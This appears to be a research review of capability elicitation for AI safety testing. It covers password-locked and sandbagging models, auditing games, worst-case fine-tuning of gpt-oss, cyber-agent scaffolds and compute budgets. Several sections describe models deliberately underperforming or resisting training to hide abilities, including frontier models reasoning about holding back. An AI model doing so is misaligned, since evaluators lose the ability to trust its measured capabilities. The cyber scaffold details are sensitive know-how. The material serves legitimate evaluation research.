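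The code explanations also fell short, even with good reference answers. The hidden behaviour there came from reinforcement learning and was better than anything the models could learn by copying the references. Training on samples of the hidden behaviour itself closed the gap, but a real evaluator would not have those samples.

**Rewards without demonstrations were less reliable.** Here the researchers trained the model using only whether each answer was correct. One method ran for 50 rounds, each time generating 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the performance on code and code explanations if the locked model already got a reasonable number of answers right. Results were worse in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked model had learned to imitate was so bad that there was little to reward. Models locked to produce random text usually recovered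 nothing. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on middling answers before the reinforcement learning often helped.

Locks that researchers add by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models (18 million parameters) with the lock from the start, on a toy task of applying a series of functions to some numbers. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which was still not much.

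There are better reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to a frontier model. A password is a simple rule, and a real model might hide an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The researchers had also deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the models, so it may have been easy to elicit. They think their results are less informative about abilities that stay hidden by accident than about sandbagging. They also didn't try to build a lock that resists fine-tuning, which a dishonest developer might do.

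### Harder tests for sandbagging

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of recovering abilities from password-locked models. Jang and colleagues report that the methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. The testers in both this study and Greenblatt's knew that an ability was hidden, whereas an evaluator with an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether there is one to find.

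AISI studied this problem with two teams of three or four people. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two models, both made from Llama 3.3 70B, sandbagged by copying the answers of a model about a ninth their size unless they received a password. The one code-named Cedar did this on many tasks, while the one code-named Oak did it only on capture-the-flag challenges. The other three were harmless, but the red team made them look suspicious. One switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, one overused double negatives, and one was a small model padded to look large.

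The blue team was not allowed to train the models during its first 160 person-hours of work, so it read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, suspected all three harmless models, and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. Prompting was especially misleading because new prompts improved Cedar's performance less than that of some harmless models. The activations had pointed to Cedar, but they also gave false alarms on double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

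In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to sixteen correct answers from a stronger model. They mostly used one answer per task. This raised Cedar's performance above the level its password unlocked, and the team increased its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But the team ran out of time to try the method on capture-the-flag tasks, missed Oak, and finished with two out of five. AISI ran that experiment after the game and found that fine-tuning on one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

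The blue team still had trouble telling whether training had revealed an ability or taught a new one. Training on one correct answer also raised a harmless model's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Training on one game of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves. Oak's score rose by 35 points after training but by only 13 with the password, so the training had presumably taught it something as well as unlocking its hidden ability.

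Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. For now, they recommend that developers fine-tune the model on the kind of task they are about to test, to remove any sandbagging. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, but it would have failed against a model like Oak that underperforms in one narrow area. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on either, so using a helpful-only model will not reveal an ability that the model hides without refusing.

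The advice is difficult for evaluators who can't fine-tune, and the evidence for it has limits. AISI used ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model, and their passwords may have made them easier to unlock than a model with its own motive to sandbag. A team that follows the advice also has to take its examples from the development set.

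Jang and colleagues studied models that resist reinforcement learning when it is used to recover a hidden ability. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries, so a model might keep an ability hidden by never making a good attempt. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen this happen by accident in mathematics, and Jang and colleagues trained models to do it deliberately on biology and AI research tasks. Their coding model passed about 65% of tests normally and about 20% when it saw signs of a safety test. Reinforcement learning barely changed the most strongly trained version. Supervised fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model restored the full ability within about 100 training steps.

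They call this recovery encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and the training behind the behaviour was narrow. They also asked whether existing frontier models would think of the strategy without special training. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their situation, but this does not show that they could keep it up for a whole training run.

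Researchers are still working on stronger locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a locked model whose internal representations, as well as its answers, change when the password is missing, which is assumed to make the ability harder to recover. The proposed method intervenes on a few of the model's internal components and does not need the password, since an evaluator who had the password would not need the method.

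Supervised fine-tuning on good examples has the best record so far as an elicitation method. To use it for dangerous abilities, a team needs examples of dangerous tasks done well, which may not exist if the model outperforms its testers. A team without such examples can instead reward good answers, but this works only if the model sometimes produces them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

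The gpt-oss study shows what a developer can do with full access. OpenAI was about to publish the weights, and testing the released version would have revealed little about what attackers could turn it into. So Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model themselves, once to maximise its capability in biology and once in cybersecurity, and kept the resulting models inside the company.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and specialist data, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model mostly with reinforcement learning, giving the biology version a web browser and the cyber version a computer terminal. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. They also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2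 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from other developers.

In biology, the training produced large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model still scored lower than o3 on every internal benchmark except one, where it scored one point higher, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

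The training barely helped in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an agent has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose the best of several proposed actions, but neither added more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. The model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so there was little hidden ability left for cyber training to bring out.

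According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. The company released the model in August 2025.

Two comparisons support that decision, and the one with rival open-weight models is stronger than the one with o3. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities. This error is on the safe side, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI having tested o3 thoroughly enough to know that it was below High. If OpenAI rated o3 too low, gpt-oss doing worse than o3 is less reassuring.

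Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Their training data was small and patchy, their agents used basic tools, and a more elaborate scaffold might have helped. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI's framework tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and unlikely to reach it with a little more training. They also warn against relying too much on comparisons with public models, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

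## Building the agent: prompts, tools and scaffold

Once the model is ready, the team has to build an agent around it. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) provides a standard loop for coding tasks, in which the agent runs commands on an isolated computer until it submits an answer or runs out of turns.

In *Language Agents as Hackers*, the same group used the loop for InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a security competition for high-school students. One puzzle gives the agent a compressed disk image and the name of the file inside it that holds the flag. The agent has to unpack the image, find the file, read it and submit the flag. It can fail at any of these steps for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge of computer forensics.

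### One run, step by step

Each run starts with a prompt. A short one that states the task and the rules for submitting will suit almost any model. A longer one can also tell the agent to keep a to-do list or not to give up early, but advice written for one product may be wrong for another. When the prompt is limiting the model's performance, the transcripts often show an agent working competently towards the wrong goal. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two Google security researchers, saw this with smaller models on puzzles whose prompt didn't say that the program contained an exploitable flaw. After they added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 26% to 72%. The addition seems fair, because a real attacker would know to look for a flaw.

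The model can then act at once, write down a thought before each action (ReAct), or make a plan and follow it (Plan & Solve). ReAct makes it easier to change course after a surprise, while a plan helps with tasks that break into known steps. Yang and colleagues compared the two with plain retrying, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On database questions, ReAct succeeded 58.7% of the time, Plan & Solve 49.1% and retrying 47.3%. On command-line tasks the order reversed, with 46.5% for retrying, 28% for Plan & Solve and 20.5% for ReAct. The comparison is biased towards retrying, because that agent could continue until the scoring program accepted its answer, while the other two had to decide when they were done.

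An agent that keeps repeating a failed command with small changes probably needs more room to reason. If it follows a bad plan to the end, it may need a looser plan or a second planning step halfway through.

The model then calls a tool. With a command line and Python, it can use any program it already knows. Specialised tools such as a debugger can save many steps, but the model has to use an unfamiliar interface, and Glazunov and Brand warn that a powerful interface can overwhelm it. The scaffold also has to be able to read the call. Yang and colleagues couldn't test GPT-3.5 on InterCode-CTF because it didn't consistently write commands in a form their software could parse. Signs of trouble at this step include malformed calls and repeated calls to programs that aren't installed.

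The computer runs the command and the scaffold passes back the result. This feedback can matter more than any other part of the loop. GPT-4 got 9.1% of the *InterCode* database questions right when it had to answer in one go, and 73.7% when it received the results of its commands and had up to ten tries. Returning the full output can fill the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but cutting it can remove a line the agent needs. A tester can check for this by comparing the raw output with what the agent received. A time limit can cause a similar problem by stopping a command just before it finishes.

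As the run gets longer, the scaffold also has to manage what the model still sees. The simplest option is to keep everything until it no longer fits in the context window. Dropping the oldest messages is also easy, but it may remove a discovery that later steps depend on. The model can write notes for itself, or the scaffold can replace a long history with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Some scaffolds also start *subagents*, separate copies of the model that search through files and report back only what they found. If the agent keeps rediscovering facts or repeating earlier work, the problem is probably its memory.

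Finally, the agent checks its answer and submits it. The model can check the answer itself, a second copy can rate it, or a program can test it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites earlier research showing that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable and that models often fail to verify their own work, so a program is the best choice where the task allows one. The program should check only what a real user could check. For example, an attacker can see whether a target program has crashed but has no answer key. The clearest sign of a problem at this step is a correct answer that appears in the transcript but never reaches the scorer.

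### Project Naptime

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests published in 2024, left out most of this loop. In its tests of finding and exploiting flaws, the model received the full source code of a small program and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw. The model couldn't run the program, and the required answer format left no space for reasoning. Meta concluded from the low scores that language models had a long way to go and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their present state.

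Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard, because human researchers find flaws by testing and revising guesses. Their agent, Project Naptime, could write out its reasoning and had up to 16 steps per attempt. It had a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter for calculations, and a debugger that showed what the program did with a given input. When the agent reported success, a separate controller checked the claim automatically. Glazunov and Brand also ran up to 20 independent attempts per task, because they found that a model rarely explored several ideas well within one attempt.

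Glazunov and Brand reported that scores rose from 5% to 100% on the buffer overflow tests, where the model must make a program print a score that is unreachable in normal use. On the advanced memory corruption tests, where the model must crash the program, scores rose from 24% to 76%. Both higher scores came from GPT-4 Turbo with 20 attempts. The 5% is Meta's result for the same model, but the 24% isn't in Glazunov and Brand's detailed results, which give Meta's figure for GPT-4 Turbo as 16%. It may come from another model in Meta's paper.

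Their results for GPT-4 Turbo make it possible to separate the changes:

| Setup | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 5% | 16% | – |
| Meta's prompt, rerun, 1 attempt | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| Same, with better crash detection | – | 32% | 26% |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts* | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 71% | 36% | 32% |
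| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 76% | 55% |

*With better crash detection on the memory corruption tasks.

On buffer overflow, most of the improvement came from the agent, which raised the score from 2% to 71% in a single attempt. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 20%, all from partial credit.

For the memory corruption tests, Glazunov and Brand added software that makes memory errors show up reliably as crashes, and this alone doubled the score to 32%. With one attempt, Naptime added just 4 points to that, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime than with Meta's prompt. The large gain appeared only when the agent also had many attempts.

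Some of these tasks also had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 76% to 55%. A fair summary for this class of task would be a rise from 26% to 55%, or from 32% to 55% if both sides get 20 attempts. That elicitation gap is still large, but much smaller than the headline gap.

Weaker models gained less. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21% on buffer overflow with Naptime and 19% with Meta's prompt, with 20 attempts each. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complex scaffold, because it has to chain several tool calls without a mistake. The missing sentence in the prompt probably also lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, as it did Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

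### InterCode-CTF and the plain agents

InterCode-CTF already had an agent loop, so improvements came from making the loop less restrictive. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles, with at most ten turns for each. When it solved a puzzle, it found the flag within three or four turns. Yang and colleagues concluded that it struggled with multi-step problems and with changing its approach.

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, suspected that the agent's design was at fault. The agent saw only its last five actions and roughly the first 500 characters of each result. The team also saw in the logs that some agents had found a flag but had no turns left to submit it. They let the agent see its full history, raised the limit on each result to 3,500 characters and allowed 12 turns. They also installed the programs that the model kept trying to use and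 turned on OpenAI's structured output feature, which forces the model to write its commands in a fixed format.

"Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents" tested different ways of organising the agent's reasoning. Plan & Solve beat the original agent, especially with a second planning step before the sixth turn. ReAct worked better and solved 83% of the hacking tasks with GPT-4o. The best design, ReAct&Plan, combined ReAct with one planning step by a stronger reasoning model, o1-preview, and allowed 30 turns. With five attempts per task, it solved 81 of 85 (95%).

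The most elaborate design, Tree of Thoughts, generated five possible actions at each step, tried them all and continued with the two most promising. It did not surpass ReAct&Plan and was less effective than running ReAct several times.

To see which parts mattered, Turtayev and colleagues started from the best agent and changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
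|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini does the reasoning and acting | 71 |

Apart from switching to a weaker model, removing structured output hurt performance most, and including it required no extra model calls. The other differences are only two to four tasks, which could easily be chance. Allowing five attempts per task may also hide the value of some parts of the agent, because it can make up for a bad tool or a missing plan by trying again.

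Petrov and Volkov later cited this work as raising GPT-4o's score from 40% to 92% in five weeks, but the 40% came from GPT-4, since GPT-4o did not exist in 2023. The 92% came from the version that used GPT-4o for planning too. The two figures also cover different sets of tasks, because Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 puzzles: twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the model to see images, and one had an answer that no longer matched the website it referred to. The 40% was measured with one attempt and the 92% with five.

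None of these differences explains the gain. Even if GPT-4 had failed all 15 omitted puzzles in 2023, leaving them out would have raised its score only to 40 of 85, or 47%, the same score Turtayev and colleagues got when they reran it. Switching to GPT-4o lowered the original agent's score to 26 of 85. With ten attempts, that agent solved 43. The improved agent, also using GPT-4o, solved 79 with five attempts, so the redesign accounts for at least 36 more solved puzzles, or about 42 percentage points.

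A better reason for caution is that the team improved the agent by studying its runs on the same puzzles that they reported, without a separate test set. Most of the changes were general and would probably help elsewhere, but some of the gain may not carry over. Another is that the models may have seen solutions in training. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy. In another run, the agent used a web address that belonged to a different puzzle. Memorised answers would have helped the original agent too, so they probably don't explain most of the rise, but a longer run gives an agent more chances to recall one.

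The results also bear on whether specialised tools are worth building. *EnIGMA* describes an agent with interactive tools for debugging programs and connecting to servers, which solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues beat that score with an agent that used ordinary commands, and concluded that specialised tools weren't necessary for strong performance. That seems right for high-school puzzles, but the result is weaker evidence about harder work, where a human specialist would also want a debugger. The comparison is also uneven, since EnIGMA's score covers all 100 puzzles and the plain agent relied partly on o1-preview.

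### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

By 2026, developers were selling agents that were far more heavily engineered than any of these. This raised doubts about METR's results, which mostly come from two scaffolds of its own. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that METR's scaffold was almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, so METR's measurements were missing much of the recent progress. The essay called this scaffold Inspect, but Inspect is a testing platform that can host many different agents. A reply pointed out that METR had tried both Claude Code and Codex.

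METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested the criticism directly. One of METR's scaffolds, also called ReAct, is a simple loop of actions and results. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals so that the agent can carry out the best one. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start subagents to search files or plan. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and their developers have tuned them for their own models.

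METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex, then compared the scaffolds by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeated the comparison many times on randomly resampled data. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

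The products sometimes behaved in ways that didn't suit the test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the overall result may be because people mostly use these products interactively and check in on the work, while its tasks require the agent to work alone.

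METR also looked for ways it might have handicapped the products. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the time horizon. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI built for Codex. It thought better prompts could improve both products moderately.

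The results are uncertain enough that Claude Code could still have a moderate advantage. The comparison may also have slightly favoured METR's scaffolds, because each model ran in the one that suited it. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. Still, the result is decent evidence that METR wasn't missing a large improvement by not using the commercial agents, at least for those two models.

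### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, by contrast, a change of scaffold greatly improved the score of one of the strongest models available. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model's best score was 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

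The main difference was memory. In the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward between moves, and its private reasoning is lost. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation gets long, although nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning. Astra could therefore build on its earlier reasoning instead of reconstructing it from notes.

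The two headline scores used different settings for how much the model reasons, but this doesn't explain the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the "none" setting, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

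OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff examined the model's runs after it scored surprisingly low. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The scaffold also started dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

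OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize confirmed the effect with its own runs of Astra. The foundation still defends the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, allowing fair comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people easily confuse results from different harnesses. Many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

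The higher score is more relevant for a safety test because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on, including an attacker with ordinary access. An outside evaluator should check that its scaffold passes the model's reasoning back at each step, which it can do without being able to read the reasoning.

### When a custom scaffold is worth building

For ordinary programming tasks with a strong model, a simple or off-the-shelf scaffold is often enough. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. More complex scaffolds were not reliably better, and one of the simplest, mini-SWE-agent, reached 76.8% with Opus 4.5. *Beyond the Model* (2026),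 which compares scaffolds on matched models, also reports that scores differ less between scaffolds when the model is stronger, though part of this may be because strong models have less room to improve on the benchmark.

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, most of them within the margin of error, but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. A team with a fixed budget could lose a lot of performance by picking a wasteful scaffold.

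Outside programming, there is less reason to expect the gap between scaffolds to close as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The largest gap on the harder tasks was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models tested. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

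That figure leaves out runs affected by a software bug, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the tools may explain part of the gap. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which probably made the scaffold's planning more useful than it would be in normal use. His results are good evidence that the scaffold can still affect how well strong models perform, but weak evidence of how large the effect is.

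An off-the-shelf scaffold also has to suit the task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on a small set of SWE-bench problems in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with a scaffold made for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one. A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best choice for its model. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on long office-style tasks in several languages, and no scaffold was best for all of them. GPT-5.5 did best in Hermes, a third-party scaffold, rather than in OpenAI's own Codex.

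It therefore makes sense to start by running two or three existing scaffolds on the development set. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers the untested hypothesis that success rises with a scaffold's complexity and then levels off. If the scaffolds score similarly, and the model reasoned badly in the failed runs despite having the right information and tools, a custom scaffold will probably add little.

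Custom work is more promising when failures come from something existing scaffolds lack or get wrong. Project Naptime gave models a way to run the program and test their guesses, and the change to ARC-AGI-3 preserved reasoning that the standard interface discarded. The team can often add the missing tool or setting to an existing scaffold instead of writing a new one. A full custom agent makes most sense for specialised work that no product covers, particularly if the relevant attacker is a skilled group that would also build one.

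## Setting the number of attempts and the token budget

On its memory corruption tests, Project Naptime made a large difference only when the agent had 20 attempts at each task. So a team that has built its agent still has to decide how much computing power to give it and how to divide that between attempts. A budget of fifty million tokens allows one long attempt, in which the agent reads results, notices mistakes and tries something else, or ten separate attempts of five million tokens, each starting from scratch.

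### When a real user could exploit extra compute

A longer attempt is useful to anyone who can pay for it and wait for the result, provided the task gives the agent feedback as it works, such as error messages. Extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a success and a failure doesn't spoil the next try. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer meets both conditions, because they can see the program crash and restart it as often as they like. On a defended network, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders. A novice who asks a scientific question ten times may get one right answer and be unable to tell it from the nine wrong ones.

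In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much it matters whether correct answers can be recognised. On a set of real programming problems, where software tests could check each solution, an open-weight model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. On mathematical word problems, a smaller model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when the researchers had to choose one answer without knowing the correct one, by majority vote or with a second model that rated the answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

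Repeated attempts can also make a cheap model competitive. In the programming test, five attempts with DeepSeek's model solved more problems than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% against 26.7%), at about a fifth of the cost. A team that allows only one attempt could therefore underestimate what a user can achieve by running a cheap model several times.

METR scores most of its tasks by the agent's average success rate rather than by whether it ever succeeds. The tasks are mostly routine steps that an autonomous agent would have to complete reliably, and an agent that succeeds at each step 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing dozens in a row. For tasks where one success would be enough to cause harm, METR suggests giving the agent perhaps ten times the budget and letting it decide how to divide that budget between long attempts and repeated ones.

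### Estimating pass@k

A team could estimate pass@5 by making five attempts and checking whether any succeeded, but the answer would depend heavily on luck. The usual method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The team makes *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, counts the *c* successes, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(*n*−*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain no success.

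Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs. Eight of the ten runs failed, so pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

This result is higher than the 67% pass@5 in the grocery example, where the agent's success rate was known to be 20%. Here the team has only an estimate of the rate from ten runs, and putting an estimated rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ gives an answer that is too low on average. If the true rate is 20% and the team repeats its ten-run test many times, this shortcut averages about 59%, while the formula above averages the correct 67%.

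A single estimate can still be far off. One success in ten runs would have given a pass@5 of 50%, and three would have given 92%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes independent attempts and needs *n* to be reasonably large relative to *k*, so ten runs are few for estimating pass@5. Attempts are not independent if a later one can build on what an earlier one left behind, as happened in RAND's test of Claude Code.

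With several tasks, the team should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. An agent that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 20%, and five attempts at each task won't improve it. An agent that solves each task on 20% of attempts has the same average, but five attempts raise its score to 67%.

Extra attempts also increase the chance of a scoring error. If the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, ten bad answers have nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one false success.

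### What a few runs can't rule out

If an agent fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is the rate *p* at which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05. To bring the limit below 5%, a team needs 59 independent runs without a success, and to bring it below 1%, it needs 299.

Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals are about 26–88% for Mythos Preview and 7–65% for GPT-5.5, so these runs alone don't establish which model is better at the task.

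Suppose a developer has to be 95% confident that its model is below a danger threshold, and the confidence interval still includes the threshold after one run of every task. METR's protocol then requires the developer to either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. If the developer keeps adding runs, it must also correct for the repeated checking, because a team that stops at the first favourable result will sometimes pass by luck.

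### The AISI and Irregular study

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests. Many models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that larger budgets had begun to make a difference.

AISI and Irregular each tested frontier models on part of their private collections of cyber tasks. Some of the models were released before November 2025 and others during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far more than usual. AISI used compaction to keep long histories manageable, and Irregular did something similar. Both older and newer models improved with the larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more and made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as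 typical tests allow.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

The long runs were not very expensive. AISI's cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. But a team needs many runs, and at $10 each, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000 for one model.

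AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size requires more additional tokens than the last. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens per attempt adds four points, the next four points take another 10 million and the four after that another 20 million.

AISI considers its samples large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. The study covered only cyber tasks, so it doesn't show whether bigger budgets would help on other kinds of task.

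### Gains across seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied that question at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They also reused AISI's results from two cyber benchmarks, for a total of twelve models and seven benchmarks.

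They changed the usual test by raising the token budget, using compaction, and letting the agent submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the agent was told after each submission whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other half, it was told only that the answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

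| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain from the extra budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
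| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

In the cyber tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on capture-the-flag tasks. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

The mathematics figure is uncertain, because the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems and the gain varied widely between models. The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because McFadyen and colleagues measured it from 7.3 million tokens, their estimate of what an agent uses under the benchmark's longest time limit of 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so many published runs probably stop much earlier. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from only 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

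HealthBench is the clearest case where a longer run didn't help, as every model's performance levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little when feedback is weak or absent.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. People who can't answer a question themselves can't give this feedback, so the 25-point gain is weak evidence of what they could achieve. Even the 9-point gain may be larger than ordinary users would see, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. On HealthBench, models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

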